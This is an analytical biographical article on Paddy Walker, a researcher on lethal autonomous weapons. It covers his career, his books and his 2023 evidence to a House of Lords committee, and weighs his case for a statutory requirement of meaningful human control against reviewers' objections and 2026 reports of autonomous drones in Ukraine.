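# Paddy Walker: career, research and evidence to Parliament on autonomous weapons

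## Walker's career and affiliations

Paddy Walker is a British researcher, company director and former cavalry officer who studies weapons that can find and attack targets without human involvement. He believes that a human must keep control of every lethal engagement and that the law should require it. He wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject, followed it with two books on modern war, and gave evidence to a House of Lords committee in June 2023. His work starts from the question of whether an army could take humans out of lethal engagements and still have a weapon that is lawful and useful. This is a more practical question than whether it is right to let a machine kill, which is the focus of much of the public argument about these weapons.

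### Autonomous weapons and human control

In *War Without Oversight; Challenges to the Deployment of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Walker (2019) defined an autonomous weapon system as a robotic weapon that can sense and act unilaterally, depending on its programming. Once someone activates it, the weapon selects a target and attacks with no further human action. Walker used nearly the same words in a later RUSI Journal article, *Leadership Challenges from the Deployment of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and again before the Lords.

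Whether autonomous weapons already exist depends partly on the definition, and three witnesses gave different ones in the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons policy, described a weapon that a commander puts into operation in an area and whose sensors then determine exactly where and when it applies force. By this definition, armed forces already have many autonomous weapons, including missile-defence systems that watch a stretch of sky and fire when a radar signature matches a stored profile. Moyes did not want to ban such systems. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, emphasised delegating the decision to kill, and therefore put systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, which react to incoming military objects,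 in a separate class.

Walker's wording is loose enough to cover both, and he told the committee that people should not get too hung up on precise definitions. He cared about agency, by which he meant the field commander's control over, and responsibility for, a specific effect. If a component such as automatic target recognition makes its own choices, a commander may seem to be in charge at the top and still not understand what the weapon will do.

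A common shorthand describes where the human stands relative to the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, a person approves each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the case Walker's thesis examines, nobody takes part after launch. Which case applies depends on how a force uses a weapon as well as how engineers build it. Moyes gave the example of sentry guns on the Korean border, which could target people autonomously, though in 2023 their operators did not use them in that mode.

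The phrase "meaningful human control" addresses the problem that a person can be in the loop and still control very little. It gained ground during the talks on autonomous weapons that states began in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the April 2016 meeting, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes derived the requirement from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a human who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts, without any real awareness of the situation, does not control the weapon in a substantive sense.

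The word "meaningful" was something of a placeholder. Roff and Moyes wrote that it mainly signalled a need for further collective definition, and that where to draw the line would be a political choice and not a purely technical one. Article 36 had called for such control "over individual attacks", while others used the term differently. The paper offered some working content all the same:

- The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent.
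- The user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, the weapon and the place where it will operate.
- A person should act while that information is still good, with some means of stepping in afterwards.
- Identifiable people should answer for the result.

According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Book Review War Without Oversight*, Walker wants control to cover the time, place and manner of a weapon's use, its targets, and its effects, so approving a launch would not be enough.

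### From the army to a doctorate

Walker graduated from Durham University and the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst, and took a commission in the 5th Royal Inniskilling Dragoon Guards, a British Army cavalry regiment. He also holds an MBA from the Johnson Graduate School of Management at Cornell University. The fullest biography, the University of Buckingham's *Dr Paddy Walker*, does not date any of this or give his rank, length of service or deployments. He described himself to the Lords as an "ex-military cavalry officer of no note a long time ago".

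The first firm date in Walker's career is 31 March 1999, when he became a director of J. Leon & Company Limited. Companies House's *Company Overview for J. LEON & COMPANY LIMITED (00236976)*, an entry in the official register of British companies, lists him as Patrick William Walker and shows him still in post. The biographies call the business the Leon Group and describe it as a family office, a private firm that looks after one family's wealth. Philanthropy Impact's *Speakers' Bios* (2025) connects the two names by introducing Walker as managing director of J Leon & Co Ltd and then of the Leon group. The company register confirms that he is a director but not that he is managing director.

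Walker then took a second master's degree, from Buckingham's School of Modern War Studies, followed by the doctorate. Only the doctorate has a date; Buckingham awarded it in 2019, twenty years after Walker joined the Leon board, so he completed it while he was a company director. The university's repository files the thesis under International Studies, in the School of Humanities and Social Sciences. Walker makes claims about machine learning and target recognition, but the thesis analyses primary and secondary sources and is not engineering research.

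Walker joined the board of Article 36 in January 2020. In 2021 he spoke with Peter Roberts on the podcast Western Way of War, where he was introduced as principal investigator of a new project, "The Future Rules of Conflict". Roberts became co-author of the first book.

### Posts held now and in the past

In July 2026, the University of Buckingham's page listed Walker as Senior Research Fellow in Modern War Studies. Other biographies describe him as a Senior Research Fellow at the university's Humanities Research Institute. The two titles seem to refer to the same post, since the witness list in the Lords transcript gives the Modern War Studies title and Walker introduces himself with the other a few lines later.

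Walker is an Associate Fellow in the Military Sciences group at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. RUSI's *Dr Paddy Walker*, which was still live in August 2026, uses that title, and Walker gave the same one to the Lords. University of Buckingham staff pages and *Dr. Paddy Walker*, a speaker page from the conference organiser Defence iQ, instead use "Research Associate". A second Defence iQ speaker page, *Paddy Walker*, uses "Associate Research Fellow". RUSI's own wording is presumably correct, and nothing suggests that Walker has held three different posts there.

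Walker was also an Associate of the Imperial War Museum's IWM Institute as of February 2026. Associates share their expertise with the institute, which works on public engagement with war and conflict. They include journalists, artists and film-makers as well as scholars, so the role is not a research appointment, unlike the Buckingham fellowship. Walker also sits on the museum's development (fundraising) committee, as the institute calls it, which is called a board in other biographies.

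Companies House's *Company Overview for ARTICLE 36 (07755941)* lists Walker as a director of Article 36 from 14 January 2020, and he was one of four active directors in April 2026. The organisation reported the appointment eight days after it took effect. The name and month of birth match those in the Leon entry, so this is the same person. As a director, Walker sits on the board, while Moyes manages the organisation day to day.

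Walker told the Lords on 8 June 2023 that he had been co-chair of the London committee of Human Rights Watch, the international human rights organisation, until "a couple of weeks ago", so he left the post around late May. No biography says when he started. By July 2026, Human Rights Watch's *London Committee* listed two other people as co-chairs and did not include Walker among the members.

Human Rights Watch's *United Kingdom* describes the committee as a group of long-term supporters who organise events, help with fundraising and outreach, and do some targeted advocacy. The organisation's researchers are separate staff. Some short biographies, including one on a RUSI event page, give the role as "London chair of Human Rights Watch", which could easily mislead readers into thinking that Walker ran the London office.

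When Walker introduced himself to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, he did not mention that he was a director of Article 36, although Moyes was giving evidence for Article 36 in the same session. The chair had asked for very brief introductions, and Walker also left out the Leon Group and the museum. His current biographies do list the Article 36 role. Listeners could learn from the introductions that Moyes co-ordinated the Stop Killer Robots campaign and that Sharkey's group was a founding member of it, but not that Walker had a link to Moyes's organisation.

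### How reliable the biographies are

Most of what is public about Walker's early career comes from a single text, which Buckingham, RUSI, Philanthropy Impact and Defence iQ all publish in nearly identical form. All four versions describe him as "Formally" co-chair of the Human Rights Watch committee, where the writer must have meant "formerly", and the IWM Institute's shorter entry repeats the error. A second, shorter biography accompanied the 2025 book and appears on RUSI's event page and in New Books Network's *Paddy Walker, "War Without Oversight"*. These six or seven matching web pages are therefore more like one or two statements, probably supplied by Walker or a publisher.

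The copying also keeps outdated information in circulation. RUSI's profile still listed the second book as due in 2024 when RUSI's own podcast page, *Episode 8*, gave the publication date as January 2025. Philanthropy Impact repeated the outdated line in February 2025, and Defence iQ did so for a conference that December. Buckingham has corrected the book's date but gives the less reliable version of Walker's RUSI title. Neither page is better on every point, so it seems safest to trust each institution about its own post and to be more careful with what it repeats about the others.

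The evidence for Walker's career varies in strength. Company filings record the two directorships, and the university's repository records the doctorate. Buckingham is also a first-hand source for the master's degree, which it awarded. The only source for Durham, Sandhurst and Cornell is the circulating biography. There is a little more evidence for his army service. Walker told a parliamentary committee that he had been a cavalry officer, and the chair replied with a remark about "the Skins", the regiment's nickname. That probably means the committee had seen a biography, not that anyone had checked it. No source contradicts any of these points, and there is no particular reason to doubt them.

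### Soldier, businessman, campaigner and academic

Walker's formal affiliation with both RUSI and Article 36 is perhaps the most unusual thing in this list. RUSI is part of the professional defence world, while Article 36 wants new international rules, including a ban on weapons that nobody can use with meaningful human control and on autonomous systems that target people. Of the three witnesses in the Lords session, only Walker introduced himself as a former officer. Moyes spoke of a background in landmine clearance and Sharkey of one in robotics.

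Walker's military background shows in how he frames the problem. His definition of agency starts from the commander in the field, and the RUSI Journal article examines how unsupervised engagements might degrade "the commander's craft". He also presents his argument to people who buy and operate the equipment. Defence iQ put him on the programme of a December 2025 conference in London on uncrewed vehicles and autonomous systems, and gave him a session on the 2025 book at another event about land operations. It is harder to judge how much authority his army years lend the argument, because they were long ago and the public record has no detail about them.

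Walker concluded in his 2019 thesis that meaningful human control should be a statutory requirement in all violent engagements. He joined the Article 36 board in January 2020, so his seat there cannot explain that conclusion. The start of his role at Human Rights Watch is undated, and he may already have been active there while writing the thesis. Both books and his evidence to the Lords came later, when he was a director of Article 36, which campaigns for much the same rule, so the directorship is a relevant interest in that work.

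## Walker's research on weapons without human supervision

In *War Without Oversight*, Walker (2019) judged unsupervised weapons on whether they were lawful and useful. A weapon could fail his test if it was unlawful, or if it was too unreliable or restricted for any commander to want.

Walker argues in the thesis abstract that armed forces already have semi-autonomous weapons and other precursors, and that several pressures push them towards weapons that pick targets by algorithm alone. Such weapons would require a "material step-change" in hardware and software. The obstacles include setting the weapon's goals, keeping its picture of the world accurate and managing how it learns. These routines depend on one another, so a weakness in one affects the rest. Walker accepts that the technology has developed fast but thinks that "fundamental fault lines endure".

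Walker's conclusion that the law should require meaningful human control depends on these difficulties and on a further premise, that armies may field unsupervised weapons before anyone has solved the problems. If the weapons simply did not work, armies would have little reason to buy them and nobody would need a law. Walker came close to stating the premise about early fielding in his evidence to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in June 2023. He described a "revolution in expectation", in which people see an autonomous weapon in a film or a presentation, assume that it exists, and start to find lethal engagements without human control acceptable.

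### The technical argument

The abstract only lists the technical problems, but Walker explained several of them in his answer to the committee's Question 113. A peer had quoted earlier witnesses who described AI as applied statistics. Walker agreed, but for him the important difference was that an autonomous weapon ties those statistics to the decision to kill.

Walker began with the commander's intent. Nobody can communicate with an autonomous weapon once it is on its way, so its code has to contain the whole battle plan in advance. People leave a lot unsaid when they give each other orders, and he doubted that programmers could capture ambiguity, context and awareness of the situation, which are hard to define precisely. Noel Sharkey told the committee about US marines in Afghanistan who had caught a group of insurgents in an alley and were about to shoot when they saw that the men were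 carrying a coffin. The marines lowered their guns and let them pass. Sharkey pointed out that if an engineer added a rule about coffins, all insurgents would carry one.

Machine learning avoids some of this rule-writing because the software learns from examples, but it needs the right ones. Walker said that weapons would need extremely specific training data, most of which does not exist, and that states keep secret the data that does. Battlefield data can be missing, duplicated, contradictory or out of date, and he called the statistical models that fill the gaps "incredibly fragile".

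An enemy also has good reason to spoil the data. If the training data represent a tank as a grey object with a large turret and a particular radio signature, Walker said that, as the enemy, he would paint the turret pink. He added that changing less than a quarter of one per cent of a picture can make an image recogniser label a banana as a pineapple. Paint alone is probably not decisive, since developers can train on tanks of many colours or add a heat sensor, but each fix leaves the enemy some other feature to disguise. However, camouflage and decoys also fool human gunners, and Walker gave no figures to show that machines do worse.

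Reading the sensors constantly takes a lot of processing power, but reading them less often leaves the weapon with outdated information. A vehicle moving at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres between readings taken ten seconds apart.

Once a new reading arrives, the weapon has to decide how far to change what it already "believes". Walker calls this problem anchoring. He described a machine that meets a pothole and has to turn 30 degrees to the right. Must it always turn 30 degrees to the right after that? If the machine learns too little it will hit the next pothole, and if it learns too much it will treat a single bad patch of road as a general rule. For a simple quantity such as distance, engineers can write the update as

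new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (new reading − old estimate),

where *k* lies between 0 and 1. If the weapon has a vehicle at 100 metres and the sensor now reads 140, a *k* of 0.25 moves the estimate to 110 metres and a *k* of 0.75 moves it to 130. A low value makes the weapon slow to notice change, and a high one makes it easy to deceive.

Walker told the Lords that no university was working on anchoring. Taken literally, that was wrong. The Kalman filter, a standard method that calculates this weighting from the expected errors, dates from 1960, and roboticists have built on it ever since. He had a better case if he meant how to interpret a reading, because a numerical weighting does not settle whether, for example, a hole in the road is wear and tear or a sign of mines.

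The thesis also lists the weapon's values, goals and "utility functions". A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and the machine takes the action with the best expected score. The abstract contains no worked example, but the legal rule on proportionality shows the difficulty. The laws of armed conflict forbid an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. A programmer might write this as *U* = *A* − *wH*, where *A* is the advantage, *H* the harm and *w* the weight given to harm. The law does not specify *w*. Commanders judge each case on its facts, but the programmer would have to set the weight, or a method for finding it, before knowing what situations the weapon will face.

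These routines feed one another. A false reading alters the weapon's picture of the scene, the recogniser then mislabels an object, and the utility function gives a good score to attacking it. If the weapon learns as it goes, it may also store the result as useful experience. Even without such feedback, errors add up. If five routines are each right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all five will be right only about 77 per cent of the time. That figure is too optimistic, because one bad input can mislead several routines at once, though engineers can add cross-checks that catch some mistakes. Sharkey said there was no formal way of testing an autonomous weapon, and that simulation could not show what it would do against other military systems.

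In Walker's last example, a commander's force sends out two identical weapons, one behind a hill and one to the right flank. By the next day they are no longer identical, because each has learned from its own experience. Someone has also issued a software update, and the commander does not know whether the weapon behind the hill received it.

The example combines two problems that have different remedies. A force can stop its weapons from learning to behave differently from one another by freezing their software before launch. Richard Moyes told the committee that a weapon that kept learning its target profiles in the field would be incompatible with effective control, though he was not sure that any existed. Freezing the software does not help with the missed update, a problem that has grown since 2023. RUSI's *Episode 128*, a September 2026 podcast with the retired US general David Petraeus,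 describes weekly software updates and new hardware every few weeks in Ukraine. Checking the software version before launch would deal with much of this problem for a short flight, but not for a weapon that stays out for days without contact.

### Effects on commanders

In the 2021 RUSI Journal article, Walker shifted his focus from the machine to the person responsible for it. His account of agency gives a likely reason why unsupervised engagements would degrade the commander's craft. Commanders develop judgement by deciding when to use force and seeing what happens, and they lose that practice if a weapon makes the choice in a way they cannot follow.

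This is an argument about what might happen. The journal's summary describes no experiment, survey or dataset on commanders, and in 2021 researchers had almost no forces with unsupervised weapons to observe. Direct evidence would require something like comparing officers who had trained with such weapons to officers who had trained without them.

The nearest evidence comes from air defence, where crews have long worked with automated systems. The University of Hertfordshire's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems in 2050* summarises research which argues that automation has, under some conditions, already made human control over specific decisions to use force "essentially meaningless". Operators have very little to do, but the task left to them is impossibly complex. They do not understand well enough how the system reaches its decisions, and they lack the time and situational awareness to think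 properly. This supports Walker's concern about people losing control of weapons, but because these operators are still supervising, it also suggests that requiring a human presence might achieve little.

Evidence from Ukraine complicates the view that machines would erode the craft of command, because exhausted officers with too much information do not practise it at its best either. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* finds that decision-support systems such as Svod make command faster and change its structure. It also describes commanders under a heavy mental load, often over years of fighting, and gives this as one reason forces look for technical help.

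Balis and O'Neill, in *Trust in AI*, take a different view of what good command will be, comparing it to a murmuration of starlings rather than an individual "kingfisher" leader. They want defence organisations to adapt training, careers and headquarters to this kind of command, and to experiment more in exercises. If they are right, some of what Walker would count as decay is a change in the skills commanders need. However, their proposals assume that people can learn to command with AI, and in Walker's hardest case the commander has nothing to supervise.

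### Autonomous target selection in Ukraine

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts believe that software chose the final target. The drone flew in a group of about six, and none transmitted radio signals. The Molniya drones that the experts examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The experts also found an Nvidia Jetson Orin inside, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) notes that it is available on resale markets.

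The computer was unencrypted, so the experts could see stored images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course. They also said its code showed what kinds of target the developers had trained it to recognise. They think an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where the software picks an object to hit, perhaps a propane tank. No one takes part after launch, which is the situation Walker examined in 2019.

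This evidence comes from one side in the war. The reporters photographed the computers in two drones, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in their article. The lack of an antenna rules out steering by radio, but a drone flying to a preset point would not need an antenna either. The evidence of autonomous targeting is therefore mostly the code, which Ukrainian experts interpreted. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and the other press accounts draw on the same investigation, so they do not independently confirm its findings.

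Ukraine is also moving towards weapons that work without human supervision. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that its forces were testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes the Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, which can recognise a target, lock on and strike with or without a pilot, even under jamming. Ukraine may have used autonomous drones to kill earlier than this. Toggweiler's *Ukraine* reported that a Ukrainian unit had killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a lorry with them in a "test" two years before.

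Such weapons were still far from standard in the summer of 2026. According to Meduza, both armies had until then used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target an operator had already chosen. In Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026), Ukrainian soldiers said that people still decide whether to attack. In September, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (2026) reported that AI could navigate and recognise targets under jamming but could not yet fully replace the operator.

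These developments have overtaken some of Walker's statements and left others standing.

| Date | Walker's statement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, 2021 | The technology may still be in its infancy, and weapons that select targets without any human interaction lie ahead | Overtaken: forces have built them and reportedly killed people with them |
| June 2023 | The weapons people imagine do not necessarily exist | Overtaken for simple attack drones, but not for a machine that can handle a whole battle |
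| June 2023 | Deployment requires a step change in hardware and software | Overtaken as a practical barrier, since a cheap minicomputer was enough; still open as a condition of lawful use |
| June 2023 | Sufficiently specific training data do not exist | Overtaken for distinctive objects; the reports give no sign of data that would reliably tell civilians from fighters |
| June 2023 | A commander may not know which software a weapon is running | Stands, and matters more with weekly updates |
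| 2025 | The real-world effectiveness of AI-enabled weapons is uncertain, as Walker and the political theorist Elke Schwarz argued in a RUSI podcast | Stands: the reports from Zaporizhzhia give no hit or error rates |

### Predictable and lawful use

A force can now build and use a weapon that picks its own target. The Molniya drone did this largely by avoiding the problems Walker lists. It flies once, to a place a person chose, and looks for familiar kinds of objects. Nobody had to write a battle plan into its code, and it does not last long enough to change from one day to the next. Walker's objections apply most strongly to a weapon that stays in the field and must handle whatever it meets. In his answer to the Lords, he did not distinguish such a weapon from a cheap, disposable drone with one narrow task.

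It is much less clear whether a force can use even the narrow kind predictably. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report, states that the drone was trying to reach the petrol station when it hit a wall, and that its debris killed the three people. Other drones in the attack failed to explode. The targeting software, the navigation or some ordinary fault could have caused the crash. To judge predictability, investigators would need to know how many drones Russia launched and how many hit the kind of object their operators intended.

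The legal question concerns the people who sent the drone to a petrol station as well as its software. If the station was an unlawful target, the violation began before the computer selected anything. A piloted drone could have killed the same three people, but in Zaporizhzhia there was no operator who could see who was near the petrol station in the last few moments and call off the attack. In *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), an opinion article for Help Net Security, the security strategist Matthew Rosenquist argues that autonomous weapons are not necessarily unlawful and that the gravest danger is governments deliberately using them against civilians. He nevertheless thinks existing law is not specific enough about weapons that select and engage targets independently.

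Walker's case now depends less on the claim that unsupervised weapons are technically impossible. Hamilton and Wood report in *Book Review* that the 2025 book finds such weapons would fall short of legal and operational expectations whether or not engineers can make them work. New hardware alone cannot refute that finding, though evidence of reliable and discriminating use would count against it.

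The events of 2026 also support a premise on which Walker's thesis depends, that armies may not wait for the problems to be solved. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that needs no link can carry on, so a force under heavy jamming gains an immediate advantage by removing the human. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. These incentives are a stronger reason for a statute than Walker could give in 2019, when he was still asking whether the weapons were feasible.

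## Walker's two books and their reviewers

In 2021, the year of his RUSI Journal article, Walker also took on a broader subject than autonomous weapons. On 28 January, the podcast Western Way of War (2021) released an episode in which he discussed his new project, "The Future Rules of Conflict", with Peter Roberts, a former naval officer who was then RUSI's director of military sciences. According to RUSI's *Episode 35*, the premise of their conversation was that technology was bringing Western states to a turning point in how they would fight, and that behaviour in current wars already differed markedly from what the West expected.

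The project probably grew into *War's Changed Landscape? A Primer on Conflict's Forms and Norms*, which Walker and Roberts published with Howgate in November 2023. Both men worked on the project, the book's subtitle includes the project's interest in norms, and they held at least some of their interviews before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The link is an inference, because RUSI, the Wavell Room and New Books Network all describe the book without mentioning the project.

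### *War's Changed Landscape?*

Walker and Roberts divide warfare into forms and norms. *War's Changed Landscape*, a review on the volunteer-run British defence website Wavell Room, quotes both definitions. Forms are the "measures and means" that states and other groups use to fight a war. Norms are the patterns of behaviour that drive how the parties act and respond to each other. For example, a drone strike would be a form, while a shared expectation about which strikes call for retaliation would be a norm.

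Walker and Roberts interviewed leaders and thinkers across Western defence and security organisations. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, much of what they heard pointed to a fluid and largely unconventional battlefield. Russia then attacked with a large conventional army, and the fighting came to resemble the trench warfare of the First World War. The Wavell Room praises Walker and Roberts for trying to work out how armed forces think and learn, and why they sometimes learn the wrong thing, instead of mocking the experts.

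According to New Books Network's *Paddy Walker and Peter Roberts, "War's Changed Landscape?"*, Walker and Roberts answer that continuity often outweighs change in war, that norms evolve slowly, and that popular media grossly exaggerate the role of technology. When RUSI advertised a talk by the two men, it drew the practical conclusion that mass as well as technology must determine the shape, size and training of armed forces. RUSI's *Recording* (2024) dates the talk to 22 February, almost exactly two years after the invasion. If the book did come out of the 2021 project, their conclusion is quite different from the "inflection point" they started with.

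The Wavell Room reviewed the book warmly, calling it "refreshingly honest" and more than a primer because it explains how fashionable ideas in defence arose and how they fit together. The review also notes that both authors belong to the think-tank world that produced some of the more outlandish claims of the past decade. Its one reservation is that the book "won't give you answers". The book ends by stressing that context is critical, and a reader could easily conclude that modern war has too many variables to yield firm lessons.

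The reviewer does not test the claim about continuity, which would be hard to test. Walker and Roberts accept that war changes and claim only that continuity often matters more, so a supporter could fit almost any new weapon into their account. The interviews are better evidence for a narrower claim, that well-placed people in the West expected a different kind of war from the one that came.

### What *War Without Oversight* adds to the thesis

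RUSI's profile of Walker calls his next book a companion to the first. Howgate published *War Without Oversight: Why We Need Humans on the Battlefield* on 24 January 2025, after planning it for September 2024. Walker had played down technological change in the earlier book, but the new one is about a technology that, in the words of New Books Network, "starts to flood fighting practices" and may leave classical ideas of tactics and strategy unfit for use. The two positions are compatible if he is really criticising military faith in technology. On this view, leaders who hurry to remove people will only "suffer defeats faster".

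The book keeps the thesis's main title, its definition of an autonomous weapon and its demand for a statute. It also keeps the argument that the weapon's software routines depend closely on one another. It probably covers behaviour more fully, since Walker told the UK Parliament in 2023 that his work after the doctorate dealt with what happens to leadership when supervision ends. The examples from the war in Ukraine must be largely new.

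Walker's conclusion has also hardened. In his thesis abstract, he wrote that armies had to overcome complex technical difficulties before they could legally deploy autonomous weapons, which left open the possibility that they would one day succeed. A trade listing for his book describes removing humans from the battlefield as "enduringly problematic - and unwelcome". Hamilton and Wood, who reviewed the book for the Australian Army Journal, report that he concludes "truly unsupervised" weapons are neither practical nor feasible for military use.

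Walker's case is still partly technical. He uses the word "wetware" for programmers' efforts to reproduce the essentials of human intelligence through code alone. An unsupervised weapon would need to understand what the things around it signify as well as recognise their shapes, because a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman or a farmer guarding sheep. Walker argues that nobody could field a weapon with this understanding without unacceptable compromises on the quality of its output, its compliance with the law and its exposure to risk.

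Walker's other arguments would apply even if the engineering improved. They are that it is difficult to hold anyone accountable, that armed forces are reluctant to adopt unproven technology, and that countermeasures are spreading. Accountability is a better basis for a permanent objection than the other two, because it would still be unclear who was responsible for a more accurate weapon's mistakes. Reluctance can disappear quickly in a war, and enemies develop countermeasures against piloted weapons too.

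Walker uses the term "Delivery Cohort" for everyone involved in getting an autonomous weapon into use, who might have to answer for it. The cohort includes more than two dozen kinds of people, among them engineers, coders, lawyers, ethicists, logisticians, manufacturers, company directors, military tacticians, politicians and diplomats. He gives some of them unexpected jobs, with neurophysiologists co-ordinating networks of weapons and biologists working on how the weapons adapt. Hamilton and Wood like the concept because it widens the discussion beyond the developer and the soldier.

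It describes well how many choices go into a weapon before a commander receives it. A programmer who sets a confidence threshold, or an official who approves a test, may do as much to determine who dies as the officer who orders the launch. But it is less useful as a guide to responsibility, because each member of such a large group can easily blame another. The list even includes people who work in non-governmental organisations, some of whom are trying to stop these weapons.

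Walker does not expect armed forces to lose interest in autonomy. Soldiers and "exquisite" platforms, the military term for very advanced and expensive equipment, are becoming more vulnerable and cost more per unit to sustain. Small, cheap machines let a force spread out and still field large numbers. In Ukraine, forces have used autonomy to keep equipment working under electronic attack and to rely less on radio. Walker accepts that autonomy is already in use for jobs like these, most of which people do badly or cannot do at all. He objects to extending it through the whole process of finding, choosing and attacking a target.

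### Walker's proposal for human control

Walker wants meaningful human control over the timing, location and method of an attack, the choice of target, and the consequences. He adds that forces should decide case by case what control is required, that people should be able to intervene in time, and that control should operate before, during and after the use of force.

The Russian drone attack in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 shows what this would require. If the Ukrainian experts are right about the drone's software, it would fail Walker's test on both the choice of target and control during the attack. An artillery crew cannot call back a shell either, but it knows roughly where the shell will land. A case-by-case standard could therefore reasonably demand more supervision of a weapon whose target is still undecided at launch.

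Specifying what people must control also helps with a common complaint about the phrase "meaningful human control". In April, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) published an argument that "human" and "control" are unobjectionable but that "meaningful" is the debate's critical weakness, because it is vague, contentious and focused on the wrong aspects of the human role. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes had conceded ten years earlier that the word was a placeholder, and Walker supplies some of the missing definition. A statute that listed time, place, manner, target and effects as the things people must control could perhaps drop "meaningful", though it would still have to specify how much control over each is enough.

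### The discussion with Elke Schwarz

Twelve days after publication, Walker discussed the book at RUSI with Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London who wrote *Death Machines*, a study of the ethics of violent technologies. RUSI's 55-minute *Recording* (2025) is open only to members. On their RUSI podcast, they also explained why they doubt that military AI works as well as marketed. RUSI lists their reasons as limited data, technical vulnerabilities and the difficulty of getting people and machines to work together.

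Schwarz was unlikely to be a hostile questioner because she belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that wants limits on armed robots. RUSI announced in *War Without Oversight in Conversation with Paddy Walker and Elke Schwarz* that questions would be off the record, so any challenges from the audience would not be public. New Books Network released a long interview with Walker that April, but its summary presents his argument without assessing it.

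### The Australian Army Journal review

Callum Hamilton and Benjamin Wood gave the book a more demanding review in the second 2026 issue of the Australian Army Research Centre's *Australian Army Journal*, which appears by authority of Australia's Chief of Army. They write with military planners and commanders in mind. They admire the book's breadth, and they think Walker set himself "a near-impossible task" and was thorough about what drives and limits autonomy. They also welcome the book as a counterweight to claims that autonomous weapons will inevitably be everywhere.

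Walker does not appear to have answered them in public, but some of what he had already written and said bears on their objections.

Hamilton and Wood think Walker concentrated on the wrong weapons, at least for people who plan, buy or command them. He wrote about machines with no human in the loop, which they call the most advanced and speculative kind. They expect that most systems in the near future will have narrow functions and a person approving or watching what they do. They think that by leaving these out, Walker missed the chance to show how control might develop in stages. His focus is partly defensible because his thesis was specifically about whether supervision could be removed, and in it he presented semi-autonomous weapons as precursors. The RUSI podcast also covered people and machines working together, which matters most when a person is still involved.

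Hamilton and Wood describe narrow functions under human supervision, but the drone since used in Zaporizhzhia apparently had a narrow function and no supervision. Weapons without a human in the loop are therefore less speculative than the reviewers suggest. But such weapons are much simpler than the machine Walker had in mind, so the reviewers are still right that he says too little about the kind of autonomy armies can use now.

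Walker's definitions are another weakness. He defines autonomous weapons in several ways, uses "supervision" and "oversight" interchangeably without defining either, and does not define "control" until the second-to-last chapter. At times Hamilton and Wood could not tell whether an argument applied to fully autonomous weapons, to narrower functions or to both. One definition they quote covers weapons that select targets and start attacks without human involvement. Walker's publisher uses the thesis's broader definition, weapons that "sense and act unilaterally". A landmine arguably meets the broader definition because it senses a footstep and explodes, but few people would say that it selects a target.

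Walker came closest to a reply when he told the Lords that people should not get too hung up on definitions, because what matters is the commander's agency. That is sensible advice for understanding the problem, but it does not work for writing a statute, because a court or an arms inspector must know which weapons the statute covers. A loose definition could catch the missile-defence systems that even Article 36 does not want to ban.

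Walker and his reviewers disagree most sharply about whether a machine decides anything. Walker writes that autonomous weapons are "the manifestation of handing over the decision to kill to a computer". Hamilton and Wood object that he treats this as a given, and that readers new to the debate will not be able to contest it. In what they call the practitioners' view, the commander decides to deploy the weapon, and the weapon carries out that decision within a range of behaviour that the Delivery Cohort has accepted during development and training. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025), a philosophical paper, takes this further by distinguishing systems that extend a user's will from systems onto which the user offloads it. It argues that even a weapon with nobody in the loop can extend its user's will and so remain under meaningful human control.

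Walker can give up the word "decision" without losing much of his argument. His account of agency requires a commander to control, and answer for, a specific effect. If software determines which of several vehicles explodes, and the commander could not have predicted which, that control is missing whether or not anyone calls the software's output a decision. The practitioners' view also depends on the Delivery Cohort knowing the range of possible behaviour well enough to accept it. Walker argues on technical grounds that they cannot know this for a weapon that learns and meets new situations. The dispute is therefore largely about predictability, which testing could partly settle. For a simple drone sent against a distinctive target, the practitioners may well be right.

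Hamilton and Wood's main criticism is that Walker does not show how to put human control into practice. They ask which law or treaty would contain the requirement, whether it would apply to uncrewed systems already in service, who would measure compliance and by what metrics, and why any state would trust the others to obey. Walker complains in the book that international talks have had little practical effect, partly because states cannot agree how to apply their principles, but the reviewers find much the same gap in his own proposal.

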